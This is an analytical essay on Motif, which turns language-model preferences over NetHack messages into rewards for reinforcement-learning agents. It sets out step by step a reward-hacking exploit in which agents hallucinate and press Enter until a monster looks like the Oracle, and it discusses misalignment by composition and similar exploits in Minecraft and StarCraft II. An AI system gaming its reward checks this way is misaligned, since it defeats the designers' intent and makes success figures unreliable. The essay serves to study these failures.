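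The experiment also leaves much of the original objection unanswered. Even the low-scoring games came from agents trained on the score, and the earliest of those agents had trained for 100 million steps. Every version also used the score as an extrinsic reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim about agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone. A more direct test would collect the messages from agents that had never received the score.

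ONI comes close to such a test because it labels messages from the agent's own games instead of using a prepared dataset. Zheng and colleagues found that one version of ONI matched Motif on the staircase tasks for levels 3 and 4, where ONI's agents never received the score as a reward. This suggests that Motif could have made much the same progress on those tasks without data from score-trained agents. But ONI's prompt contains the same hint about monsters, gold and stairs, so its results don't show how much the hint contributes.

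Outside NetHack, Motif has failed when the language model had neither prior knowledge of the environment nor a stated goal. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) uses Motif as a baseline in a series of environments with no stated task, with data collected by an RND agent. The reward model predicted the annotator's preferences on held-out pairs only 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, and the annotator wrongly assumed that the task was to go somewhere. The annotator appears to have been a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a newer model than Llama 2, so a weak model probably wasn't the main problem. In NetHack, by contrast, a language model can work out what counts as progress even without a hint because it has read about the game.

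The study is weak evidence about the original method, because its version of Motif compared stretches of play instead of single messages, and it wrongly describes Motif as first demonstrated on Crafter. Still, it suggests that Motif depends on the annotator having information about what counts as progress, whether from the prompt or from its training data.

### The size of the annotator

If Motif depends on the annotator's knowledge, a larger language model should produce a better reward. Klissarov and colleagues tested this with the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On the staircase task for level 3, agents trained with larger annotators succeeded more often. On the oracle task, agents trained with the largest annotator succeeded much more consistently than those trained with either smaller one. They estimate that the two smaller models needed 32 and 40 GPU hours per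 100,000 pairs, and the largest only about twice as much. They took these results as a hint that better language models would lead to better agents.

Zheng and colleagues (2025) reran Motif with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of a newer model, Llama 3.1, as annotators. They found no significant difference between the two on either the score task or the oracle task, and used the smaller one in their remaining experiments.

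These findings can both be right. Judging a message such as "You find a hidden passage." doesn't take much knowledge, so a larger model helps little once a smaller one judges such messages well. Perhaps Llama 3.1 8B reached that level and Llama 2 7B didn't. Zheng and colleagues similarly consider the smaller model sufficient for evaluating messages on these two tasks.

The evidence for "no difference" is limited, though. Zheng and colleagues trained five agents per annotator, which is enough to detect a large difference but could easily miss a moderate one. They didn't repeat the level 3 staircase task, and Klissarov and colleagues don't report an effect of annotator size on the score task, so the two comparisons overlap only on the oracle task. Success on that task mostly depended on whether agents found the exploit, so it is a poor measure of an annotator's judgment.

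If small models now judge these messages well enough, the main limit on Motif's reward is how little information the messages contain.

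## How the trained agents played

Two agents with the same score can play very differently. To see how Motif changed behavior, Klissarov and colleagues compared agents from the score task on monsters killed, experience level, survival time, depth and gold. A hero earns experience points mainly by killing monsters, and each new experience level makes the hero tougher.

The three kinds of training led to three styles of play:

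- Agents trained only on the score rushed down the dungeon and picked up gold on the way.
- Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward survived longest. They killed more monsters and reached higher experience levels than the score-trained agents.
- Agents trained on both rewards also learned to fight well, but they used their strength to go further down. This shortened their lives compared with the intrinsic reward alone, and brought in more gold and a higher score.

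An agent that lives longer has more time to kill monsters, and kills bring experience, so a difference in survival could account for much of the differences in the other measures.

### Why the score encourages a rush downward

*Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4* (O'Donnell, 2003) lists the scoring rules for a slightly older version of the game than the learning environment uses. Killing a monster earns 4 points for each experience point it is worth, each new dungeon level earns 50 points, and each gold piece earns 1 point. A newt is worth 1 experience point, so reaching a new level earns about as much as killing twelve newts.

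In O'Donnell's list, players receive the points for depth and gold at the end of the game. The learning environment must award these points sooner, because Klissarov and colleagues report that agents received a reward on entering a new level, which led them to descend.

These rules penalize death only lightly, by deducting a tenth of the points for gold. A hero who dies early mainly loses the points it would have earned by playing on, and discounting makes those count for less. Each new level brings more dangerous monsters, and a hero who has skipped most of the fights on the way down is poorly prepared for them.

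Küttler and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2020. As their agents learned to fight and descend, they died less often from starvation and traps and more often from attacks by gnome lords, gnome kings and even mind flayers. Their score-trained monks reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. At 50 points per level, depth would account for about 220 of the monks' average score of 748.

Klissarov and colleagues don't trace the longer survival under the intrinsic reward to particular messages, but the episodic count may explain it. Repeated descents earn little because the game displays the same message each time. "Welcome to experience level 3.", which also ranks near the top, has a number that changes with each level gained. If the reward model gives the messages for levels 4 and 5 similar rewards, which is likely because they share nearly all their characters, each one earns the full reward,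 as does the first kill of each kind of monster. An agent can therefore earn more from a long life with many fights than from a quick descent, and it stops earning reward when it dies. It still has some reason to go deeper, because new dungeon levels have new kinds of monster.

### Killing the pet

The hero starts with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, which can help by killing monsters and picking up objects. Score-trained agents killed their pet 99.4% of the time, with a spread of 0.63 percentage points. Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward killed theirs 33.4% of the time, with a spread of 25.14 points, and scored higher than the score-trained agents.

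Klissarov and colleagues give two reasons why the score favors killing the pet. Killing it earns points, as killing any other monster does. It also removes a competitor, because the hero earns nothing for a newt that the pet kills first. NetHack lowers the hero's luck as a punishment, which can make later prayers fail, but luck isn't part of the score.

According to O'Donnell, players get points equal to the hit points of any pets standing next to the hero, but only if they escape the dungeon or win the game. None of these agents came close to winning. Küttler and colleagues note that many successful strategies depend on taking good care of the pet, so killing it is usually a mistake for a player who wants to win. But for an agent that will probably die in the first few levels, killing the pet is an easy way to gain points.

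The intrinsic reward doesn't directly penalize the agent for harming its pet. Messages about kicking a kitten rank near the bottom, but all messages below the median earn zero reward, so the agent loses nothing by kicking. The only change is that it no longer earns game points for the kill. The published rankings don't include the message for killing a pet, which may even earn a reward, since it begins with the same words as "You kill the newt!"

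If the spread of 25 points is a standard deviation across training runs, as in the main experiments, some agents probably killed their pet rarely, while others with the same reward did so in more than half their games. Klissarov and colleagues give no figure for agents trained on both rewards, whose total reward still included the points for killing the pet. The result also depends on the prompt, since one that favored combat produced a reward model that encouraged attacks on the pet.

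### The highest- and lowest-ranked messages

To find out what the reward model encouraged, Klissarov and colleagues computed its reward for every message in a held-out part of the dataset and listed the messages at both ends of the ranking. The table gives a selection for the default prompt:

| Kind of event | Among the highest-ranked | Among the lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | "The door opens." "You find a hidden passage." "With great effort you move the boulder." | "Thump!" |
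| Fighting | "You kill the cave spider!" "You hit the gnome lord!" | "You miss it." "It hits!" |
| Pets and other characters | none | "You kick the kitten." "Really attack Sneem?" |
| Health and food | "You feel healthy!" | "You collapse under your load." |
| Hard to explain | "It's a wall." "A kobold lord blocks your path." | "You swap places with your kitten." "Everything looks SO boring now." |

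Most of these rankings make sense. The top of the list is mostly exploration, successful fights and useful objects, while the bottom includes attacks on pets and other characters, and badly timed actions, such as trying to drink a potion that is too hot.

The messages in the last row are odder. "It's a wall." appears after the same sort of bump as "It's solid stone.", which Llama 2 had rated no better than a blank message. Swapping places with a kitten is harmless and happens whenever the hero walks into it. "Everything looks SO boring now." appears when the hero stops hallucinating, which is usually an improvement.

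Experienced players recognize another high-ranked message, "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol," as a sign that the level has a vault full of gold. Llama 2 may have preferred the message for this reason or for its length. Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias toward longer messages, but it doesn't show at the extremes of the ranking. The messages on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked lists both average about 30 characters, and one of the longest is on the lowest-ranked list.

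A clearer pattern involves the word "it", which NetHack uses for a monster the hero can't see. Five of the sixteen lowest-ranked messages mention such a monster, while the highest-ranked messages about fighting all name the opponent. This might reflect sound judgment, because fighting an unseen monster is dangerous, or it might reflect the annotator's preference for more detailed messages.

Mistakes at the bottom of the ranking are mostly harmless because anything ranked below the median earns no reward. Mistakes at the top can mislead the agent, but the reward for an event shrinks each time it repeats, so the agent can't earn much by walking into walls all game.

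The lists also don't show how much reward the agents got from each message, since a message can rank first and hardly ever appear. The code released with Motif includes a script that lists the top messages from each game a trained agent plays. That output would be a better guide to what the agent learned to seek, but the paper reports only the rankings.

### Paying for a door before anyone looks behind it

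The highest-ranked message is "The door opens." Opening a door is useful only because there may be stairs, gold or another room on the other side. Klissarov and colleagues call this kind of reward anticipatory, because the agent receives it before finding anything.

An anticipatory reward helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose the agent finds a staircase behind one door in four, 200 steps after opening the door, and the staircase earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, opening a door is worth 0.25 × 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20 on average. Without an anticipatory reward, the agent has to learn this value from experience. Three doors in four lead to nothing, and when a door does lead to a staircase, the reward arrives after 199 other actions that might have caused it. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the door opens.

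The 0.20 in this example is the door's value, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect after opening it. As the agent plays, PPO trains a value function, which estimates this value for every situation, and uses it to evaluate actions. Motif's reward resembles a rough value function that is available from the start of training, because the annotator already associates doors with progress.

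Novelty methods such as RND help less here because the agent must still learn which ordinary actions tend to lead to something new.

Klissarov and colleagues compare this with how people teach. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied people training a simulated robot. The teachers used the reward signal to comment on what the robot had done and to guide what it should do next. When the researchers changed the robot to use this guidance, it learned significantly better on several measures. The parallel with Motif is loose, because Motif's annotator evaluates an event that has already happened and receives no information about what the agent might do next.

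Klissarov and colleagues suggest that anticipatory reward may explain Motif's strong performance. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for example by removing the rewards for doors and passages while keeping those for kills. A high rank also doesn't prove that the annotator anticipated what would follow, since it may have preferred "The door opens." only because the message sounds like a success.

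### How Motif differs from potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and it carries a known risk. The learner may settle on behavior that earns the added rewards but does badly on the original task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ, a function that gives each situation *s* a number, such as a guess at how promising it is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an added reward of

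*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole game, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, provided the potential is zero once the game is over. The total added reward then depends only on where the agent started. The agent's actions can't change that total, so the policy that was best without the added reward is still best with it.

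For example, let the potential be 1 when a certain door is open and 0 when it is closed, with γ = 0.999. Opening the door gives a reward of 0.999. Closing it on the next step gives −1, which discounting shrinks to −0.999, so the agent gains nothing overall from opening and closing the door, even without an episodic count.

With Motif's reward, by contrast, the agent keeps what it earns for opening the door and then earns more for whatever it finds on the other side. The count limits how much it can gain from repeating the same event, but the total still depends on what the agent does. A detour that produces several new messages can therefore gain the agent more than it loses in extrinsic reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed not to change which policy is best when nothing more is known about the environment.

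Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards to Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, has the same effect as raising its initial estimates by the potential. The potential then acts as a first guess, which experience corrects. If doors usually lead to empty closets, the agent learns to ignore them. By contrast, an agent trained with Motif still earns a reward for opening a door in each new game, no matter how many empty closets it has found.

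Without the guarantee, when agents are trained on both rewards, the policy that maximizes the sum may do poorly on the extrinsic reward. This matters less for agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone, because they have no other task.

However, such a guarantee would also preserve the score's faults. If the policy that maximizes the score kills the pet, that policy would still be the best one after potential-based shaping. Motif's reward can change which policy is best, so it can make sparing the pet the better choice.

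### What "human-like" means here

Klissarov and colleagues describe the agents' behavior as generally aligned with human intuition. In the forum post on Motif, D'Oro writes that agents trained on the intrinsic reward play conservatively and go deeper only when it is safe. A commenter, quiet_NaN, objects that "safe" is a very relative term in NetHack. Exploring a level before leaving it is sensible, but a hero can't stay on the first level forever, because the occasional goblin or lichen corpse won't prevent starvation.

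One of Motif's two lead researchers accepted the point and replied that Motif's agents do go down some levels, but less aggressively than the score-trained agents, which tend to descend fast, get surrounded by enemies and die. In that sense, Motif was perhaps playing "a bit more safe given its abilities". This comparison doesn't establish that either kind of agent plays like a person.

The behavioral measures don't establish it either. Living longer and killing more monsters are signs of competence in any player, human or not. Not all humans try to gain experience quickly. Küttler and colleagues note that some deliberately delay it, because the game generates stronger monsters for more experienced heroes. Others try to win without killing anything.

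The pet result is better evidence, because the score gives agents a strong reason to kill the pet and Motif's agents killed it much less often. But Klissarov and colleagues rely on their intuition that most people wouldn't kill a pet unless forced to, and they give no figure for how often players kill theirs.

Motif could have compared its agents with human players. By 2020, a public NetHack server held recordings of over five million games played by people. Researchers could use such recordings to measure how often players kill their pets, or what experience level they have reached when they first enter dungeon level 4. They could then test whether Motif's agents come closer to those figures than score-trained agents do. The comparison would need to separate beginners from experts, since an agent might resemble only one group.

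## The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

Motif's agents succeeded at the oracle task 30% of the time while hardly leaving the first dungeon level. Klissarov and colleagues learned how by watching the successful agents play.

### How the exploit works

The agents had learned to make an ordinary monster look like the Oracle. The Motif paper and D'Oro's forum post describe the same sequence:

1. The agent runs in circles on the first level and survives for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a kind of monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
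2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
3. The hero starts to hallucinate. The bottom of the screen shows "Hallu", and monsters now appear as random creatures, many of them from other parts of the game.
4. The agent finds a monster and stays next to it without attacking, although it would normally fight.
5. The monster's appearance keeps changing. It might look like a yeti, then like something else, and eventually like the Oracle. The environment then counts the task as complete and pays the reward.

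The last step works because the environment gives the reward whenever the displayed map shows the Oracle's symbol next to the hero, without checking which creature is really there. In the Motif paper's notation, the reward is R(*o*), a function of the observation *o*, which is what the screen shows. The goal, however, concerns the state *s*, which is what the dungeon contains. The screen and the dungeon normally agree, because the Oracle's symbol appears only where the Oracle is. During hallucination, a newt can appear as the Oracle, and R(*o*) is the same as if the Oracle were there.

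A reader of the forum post asked whether the language model had suggested the trick. Another commenter, who had talked to one of the researchers, replied that it hadn't and that the agent had found the trick through reinforcement learning.

Still, the annotator's preferences probably helped with the early steps. Messages about killing monsters and prompts to eat a corpse both rank near the top for the default prompt, so an agent would likely earn intrinsic reward for killing a yellow mold and trying to eat it. The intrinsic reward doesn't favor standing peacefully beside a monster, so the agents must have learned that from the extrinsic reward, probably after a few accidental successes. If an agent eats a yellow mold and then gets into a fight, there is a small chance each turn that its opponent will look like the Oracle, and these chances add up over two billion steps of training. Reaching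 the real Oracle by accident is much harder, because the hero has to survive at least four more levels.

### A reader's arithmetic

quiet_NaN, the commenter who had questioned whether Motif's agents played safely, also doubted this account. NetHack has about 385 types of monster. If each is equally likely to appear, the chance that a hallucinated monster looks like the Oracle at least once in *n* turns is

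1 − (384/385)ⁿ

This probability reaches 30% at about 137 turns. A first-level hero is unlikely to survive that long next to a hostile monster without fighting back. A pet wouldn't attack, but it would move away, and because pets are faster than the hero, the hero would spend much of the roughly 200 turns of hallucination chasing it.

The objection is even stronger because the 30% success rate covers all games, including those in which the agent died early or never met a yellow mold. Once the hero was hallucinating, the chance of success must have been higher than that. Even 200 turns beside a monster would give only a 41% chance.

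quiet_NaN wondered whether the check simply looked for the character @, which the Oracle shares with some 80 other monsters. But then the agent could have walked up to a shopkeeper on level 2 or 3, with no need to hallucinate.

One of Motif's two lead researchers looked into it and found a different explanation. The check does require the Oracle specifically, but pressing Enter changes how hallucinated monsters look without any game time passing, so a monster can't attack between presses. The agent stands next to a monster and presses Enter until it looks like the Oracle.

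Each press still counts as a step in training, so discounting makes the delayed reward worth slightly less. With a chance *p* = 1/385 per press and a discount factor γ, the expected value of the reward, as a fraction of its full value, is

*p*γ / [1 − (1 − *p*)γ]

For γ = 0.999, this is about 0.72. The agent needs 385 presses on average, but the wait reduces the reward's value by only 28%, and the monster poses no danger to the agent.

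Neither the paper nor the original post mentions the Enter key. Both describe the agent as trying to survive the encounter, which makes the exploit seem to depend on endurance. The researchers watched the agents closely enough to discover the hallucination, but they seem to have overlooked the step that made it reliable until a reader did the arithmetic.

### The repaired task

Klissarov and colleagues also built a version of the task called oracle-sober, which counts a success only if the hero isn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still made progress on it, though they succeeded less often than on the original task. So Motif could help agents reach the real Oracle, but the original success rate overstated how often they did.

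Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone did slightly better than the baselines on the repaired task. This seems to conflict with D'Oro's statement that such agents never found the Oracle, because any success on the repaired task would also count on the original one. Perhaps they succeeded so rarely that "never" was a fair approximation.

The researchers thought a more specific prompt could raise the success rate. The dungeon splits into two branches on the way down, and the Oracle lives in only one, so the prompt could encourage agents to take that branch.

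They call the repaired task "un-hackable", which claims too much, because the new condition blocks only the one exploit they knew about. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the Oracle story in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of surprising behavior by AI systems, and warn against ever assuming that an environment has no exploits left. In another of their cases, agents rewarded for damaging enemies in StarCraft II battles let enemy shields regenerate so they could damage them again. After this exploit was patched, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself.

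### The argument for misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues saw in the exploit a more general problem, which they named misalignment by composition. They define it as misaligned behavior that emerges from optimizing a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behavior when optimized alone. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents trained only on the extrinsic reward don't exploit the check. They never find the Oracle and learn nothing useful.
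2. Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward don't exploit it either. They explore, fight and play fairly cautiously.
3. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards do exploit it.
4. Therefore, even if each reward leads to acceptable behavior, their sum may not.

D'Oro's explanation for the result is that the intrinsic reward makes the agent more capable, and a more capable agent has more ways to exploit the extrinsic reward. D'Oro suspects that the problem could be worse for more powerful agents in open-ended environments. Developers often train chat models on several rewards at once. Some of these rewards may conflict, and combining them could produce behavior that none would produce alone.

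The first premise is the weak point. D'Oro counts the agent trained on the extrinsic reward as aligned because it does nothing wrong, while acknowledging that it is incompetent. But an agent that never receives a reward can't learn what the reward encourages. Its behavior shows that the Oracle is hard to find, but doesn't show what a more capable agent would do with the same reward.

### Was the reward flawed all along?

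A simpler reading is that the extrinsic reward was always flawed, and the intrinsic reward only made agents competent enough to exploit it. Dharna and colleagues lean this way, describing the case as "a familiar kind of reward hacking" by a much more competent agent.

The repaired task supports this reading. The researchers changed only the condition for the extrinsic reward and still added the intrinsic reward to it, yet the agent no longer gained by hallucinating. If adding the rewards had been the root of the problem, fixing one of them shouldn't have been enough to remove the exploit.

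Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from Minecraft just before the Oracle story. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to imitate people playing the game, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining certain items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without having been crafted. It can't be used, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned the trick and failed to make the real tools it needed. As in NetHack, the reward depended on what the game displayed, and a capable agent found a way to change the display. This agent became capable by imitating people, so the exploit didn't require a second reward.

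A similar experiment in NetHack would be more direct. Researchers could first train an agent on Motif's intrinsic reward alone, then remove that reward and continue training on the original oracle reward. If the agent learned to hallucinate the Oracle, this would show that it needed the skills from the first stage but didn't need to train on both rewards at once. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because without the intrinsic reward the agent might lose its skills before it succeeded.

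Competence isn't the whole explanation, because with a slightly reworded prompt, Motif's agents went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, even though the flawed check was still in place. In Minecraft, an agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games didn't fall for the inventory trick, and the researchers thought this was because it had learned the basics of crafting more firmly. A flaw in the reward makes an exploit possible, but whether an agent finds it also depends on what the agent has already learned to do.

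### Sound rewards and untested ones

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a reward to lead to aligned behavior. It could mean that the agents trained on the reward so far have behaved acceptably, or that the behavior that earns the most reward is the behavior its designers want. The oracle reward met the first standard until Motif, but it never met the second. An ideal learner would take the quickest and most reliable route to the Oracle's symbol, and for a fragile first-level hero that route could easily go through the yellow mold.

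Facebook AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* describes the seven original tasks, including the oracle task, as "only proxy tasks" for measuring what current models could do. The oracle task contains two proxies. Finding the Oracle stands in for playing NetHack well, and the symbol on the screen, the proxy that failed here, stands in for finding the Oracle.

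Two rewards that each make the right behavior optimal can still have a bad sum. Suppose an agent can behave in three ways, two of them acceptable, and that they earn these rewards:

| Behavior | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Acceptable B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Unacceptable C | 8 | 8 | 16 |

An ideal learner chooses A under the first reward and B under the second, but C under their sum. C isn't the best choice under either reward alone, so this is misalignment by composition, not caused by a flaw in the learner.

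The Oracle exploit earns the same full extrinsic reward as finding the real Oracle, so it could be the best behavior for that reward even without Motif. It therefore isn't an example of two sound rewards combining badly, although the table shows that this can happen in principle.

The case is better evidence that developers need to check the behavior of the final agent, even if they have already tested every part of its training. A developer who tested each reward separately, with the agents available in 2023, would have seen nothing wrong with either. Dharna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms tested in this environment hadn't uncovered the exploit. The success rate wouldn't have revealed it either, since the environment recorded a hallucinated Oracle as an ordinary success. Any improvement in an agent's abilities can expose a flaw like this, whether it comes from an added reward,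 a better learning algorithm or imitation of people.

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) argues that integrating intrinsic and extrinsic motivations in the most powerful language models increases the risk of negative interactions between the two. But it associates intrinsic motivation with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabeled data, and extrinsic reward with human approval. This combination is much looser than adding two rewards at every step, as the NetHack agent does, so the NetHack result gives the argument only limited support.

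### What later researchers did with the task

Zheng and colleagues kept the oracle task when they tested ONI. They noted that earlier work had solved it through reward hacking, but included it "for completeness" because it was still a difficult problem with a sparse reward. This is reasonable for testing whether an agent can find a rare source of reward, but it makes the results hard to interpret as a measure of play. The version of ONI that matched Motif on every other task fell short on this one. We can't tell from success rates alone whether its agents were worse at reaching the Oracle or just exploited the check less often.

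*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) replaced the task with reaching Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives. The stated reason is that a player can win without interacting with the Oracle but has to reach Delphi on the way. The change also makes the hallucination trick useless if the task checks the hero's actual location, because hallucination changes how monsters look but doesn't move the hero to another level. MaestroMotif also trains its agents without adding an extrinsic reward, which avoids the combination that led to the exploit.

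On the new task, in the MaestroMotif experiments, Motif's agents reached Delphi only 2% of the time, which suggests how difficult the real journey is. They trained without an extrinsic reward for getting there, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% on the original task.

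## How the prompt changed what agents did

Users can change Motif's reward by rewriting the ordinary English prompt that shapes the annotator's preferences. Klissarov and colleagues tested several prompts on the same 500,000 pairs of messages. For each prompt, they trained a new reward model on Llama 2's answers and new agents on the resulting reward. Some prompts gave the annotator a hint or told it to favor a particular style of play. Another only reworded the default prompt, yet agents trained with it behaved completely differently on the oracle task.

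### A one-sentence hint

The zero-knowledge prompt is the default prompt without the hint about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. Its name is slightly exaggerated, because the instructions still identify the game as NetHack, and Llama 2 can use whatever it learned about the game in training.

Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward did well on the score task without the hint, and significantly better with it. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that a user can quickly and intuitively add knowledge to an agent with a single sentence. The hint describes how to earn points, so a higher score is unsurprising. The comparison doesn't show whether the hint also helped agents survive longer or play better in other ways.

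The hint may have worked by changing what Llama 2 treated as the goal of NetHack before it compared any messages. Its published answers fit this explanation. When the researchers simply asked what it knew about NetHack, it described the goal as retrieving the Amulet of Yendor and added that a player must "fight or evade monsters", collect useful items and solve puzzles. In two sample answers to the default prompt, it instead described the goal as descending through the dungeon, collecting treasure and killing monsters, while avoiding death and reaching the Amulet. The first three activities are the three in the hint, and evading monsters is no longer mentioned. However, two answers are weak evidence, especially as the questions also differed in other ways.

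### The Gold Collector, the Descender and the Monster Slayer

In a second experiment, Klissarov and colleagues tried to produce three specialists. They replaced the hint with two sentences, one about what the annotator should prefer and one about what it should never prefer:

| Agent | What to prefer | What never to prefer | Gain over the zero-knowledge prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | "Prefer agents that maximize their gold." | Agents that "maximize the score in other ways", such as by engaging in combat or killing monsters, or that go down the dungeon | 106% more gold (64% to 157%) |
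| Descender | "Prefer agents that go down the dungeon as much as possible." | Agents that "maximize the score", such as by engaging in combat, or that "collect ANY gold" | 17% more descents (9% to 26%) |
| Monster Slayer | "Prefer agents that engage in combat, for instance by killing monsters." | Agents that "collect ANY gold" or that go down the dungeon | 150% more kills (140% to 161%) |

The results are averages over five training runs. None of the intervals includes zero, so the prompts clearly changed what the agents did. In a blog post on Motif, Klissarov and colleagues call steering an agent this way surprisingly easy. That seems fair for gold and combat, since the agents collected about twice as much gold and killed two and a half times as many monsters, but the Descender improved much less.

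One likely reason is that the zero-knowledge prompt already favored descending. Llama 2 learned in training that the Amulet lies at the bottom of the dungeon, so it can treat stairs as progress without an instruction to do so. The Descender's prompt is also slightly contradictory, because it includes an instruction never to prefer agents that maximize the score, but each new dungeon level adds to the score.

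The choice of measure may also make the gain look smaller than it was. The paper's table lists "descents", but its text describes the measure as the dungeon level reached, and every hero starts on level 1. If agents with the zero-knowledge prompt reached level 2 on average, a 17% increase would take the Descender to level 2.34. The average number of descents would then rise from 1 to 1.34, an increase of 34%.

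The table compares all three specialists with an agent trained with the zero-knowledge prompt. The default prompt already encourages killing, collecting gold and descending, so an ordinary Motif agent may do more of each than that baseline agent. The table therefore doesn't show, for example, how much more gold the Gold Collector finds than an ordinary Motif agent.

### The messages that rose in rank

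To see how the prompts had changed the reward, the researchers compared each specialist's reward model with the one from the zero-knowledge prompt. The scale of a reward model is arbitrary, so they compared ranks instead of the rewards themselves. They ranked the same held-out messages under both models and listed the ten that rose furthest for each specialist. This is a selection:

| Agent | Messages that rose furthest |
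|---|---|
| Gold Collector | "In what direction?" "$ - 2 gold pieces." "You hear someone counting money." "You see here a tin." "The door resists!" |
| Descender | "In what direction?" "The door resists!" "You can see again." "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." "You swap places with your kitten." "You see here a tin." |
| Monster Slayer | "You hit the newt." "You miss the newt." "The goblin hits!" "The jackal bites!" "Really attack the little dog?" |

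The paper's main table lists some of these as the messages each reward model preferred most, but according to the appendix, they are the ones that gained most. A message can gain a lot and still rank low.

Several of the changes make sense. Five of the Gold Collector's ten messages report picking up gold, and two more describe the sound of someone counting money. NetHack displays "In what direction?" when a player uses a command that needs a direction, such as opening a door. The researchers interpret the message's rise as another anticipatory reward, since there may be gold behind the door.

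None of the Descender's ten messages mentions stairs, perhaps because "You descend the stairs." already ranked so high with the zero-knowledge prompt that it had little room to rise. One message that did rise is about finding a hidden door, which helps a hero explore. But some of the movement is probably noise. The full moon message depends on the date the game starts, so no agent can learn to cause it, and "You see here a tin." is on both lists even though a tin of food has little to do with gold or stairs.

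The Monster Slayer's list closely follows the wording of its prompt, which favors agents that "engage in combat", including those that are losing. Four of the ten messages report a monster hitting or biting the hero, and another reports that the hero missed. The Monster Slayer still killed far more monsters, presumably because an agent that gets into more fights also wins more of them.

### Attacks on the pet

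The most troubling message on the Monster Slayer's list is "Really attack the little dog?" With the default prompt, messages about kicking a pet rank near the bottom. Klissarov and colleagues write that the reward encouraged attacks on the pet because the combat prompt recommended fighting regardless of the target. The annotator seems to have applied the instruction literally, without the exception for pets that most people would assume.

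The published ranking doesn't show how much this affected the agent. The message earns a reward only if it rose above the median, and a large rise from near the bottom might not have taken it that far. The game displays the message as a question before the attack, so the agent would get any reward as soon as the question appears, even if the agent then answers no. The researchers don't report how often the Monster Slayer killed its pet.

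### What became of the prohibitions

Each specialist's prompt has a prohibition as well as a preference, but the results cover only the preference. Klissarov and colleagues report gold for the Gold Collector, depth for the Descender and kills for the Monster Slayer, but not how many monsters the Gold Collector killed or how much gold the Monster Slayer picked up. A Gold Collector that doubled its gold would therefore have the same entry in the table whether or not it killed fewer monsters.

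There is good reason to doubt that the prohibitions held, even if the annotator obeyed them perfectly. Suppose it ranked every message about killing below every other message. Motif gives no reward for messages that score below the median, so the Gold Collector would earn nothing for a kill, the same as for a dull message. The word "never" in the prompt would therefore remove the reward for killing without adding a penalty.

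An agent may still benefit from doing what the prompt forbids. If a jackal stands between the hero and a pile of gold, the Gold Collector can kill the jackal without losing reward and then reach the gold. Going down the stairs also leads to new rooms with more gold. To enforce a prohibition, the reward would need to keep some negative values. Counting kills, gold and depth for all three agents would have shown whether this was a problem in practice.

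### A test of two opposite goals

In the 2025 version of their ONI paper, Zheng and colleagues trained agents without extrinsic reward on two opposite goals: collecting gold without killing monsters, and killing monsters without collecting gold. They counted both gold and kills for every agent. The goals used the wording of the Gold Collector and Monster Slayer prompts, so both also ruled out going down the dungeon, but the researchers didn't measure whether agents did so.

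They compared two ways of turning a goal into a reward. One was their simplified, word-matching version of ELLM. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, such that words with related meanings have similar vectors. It then adds up the vectors in the message and the vectors in the goal, and calculates

reward = cos(message vector, goal vector) / *N*³

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two sums, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and *N* is the episodic count.

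This reward can't represent a prohibition properly, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. "Collect gold, never kill monsters" and "kill monsters, never collect gold" contain the same five words, so they have the same goal vector, and any given message earns the same reward under both. The goals in the experiment were nearly rearrangements of each other, since 20 of the 25 words in the combat goal also appear in the gold goal. As expected, the two agents behaved almost identically.

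The other reward used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label each message as helpful or unhelpful for the goal. Agents trained on these labels did differ, with one concentrating on gold and the other on combat. The paper is inconsistent about which version of ONI produced this result. One caption names ONI-classification, which trains a small network to predict the labels. The main text, main caption and plot legend name ONI-retrieval, which looks up each message's label in a table. The appendix also lists the prompts for this test under ONI-retrieval, so the mention of ONI-classification is almost certainly a mistake.

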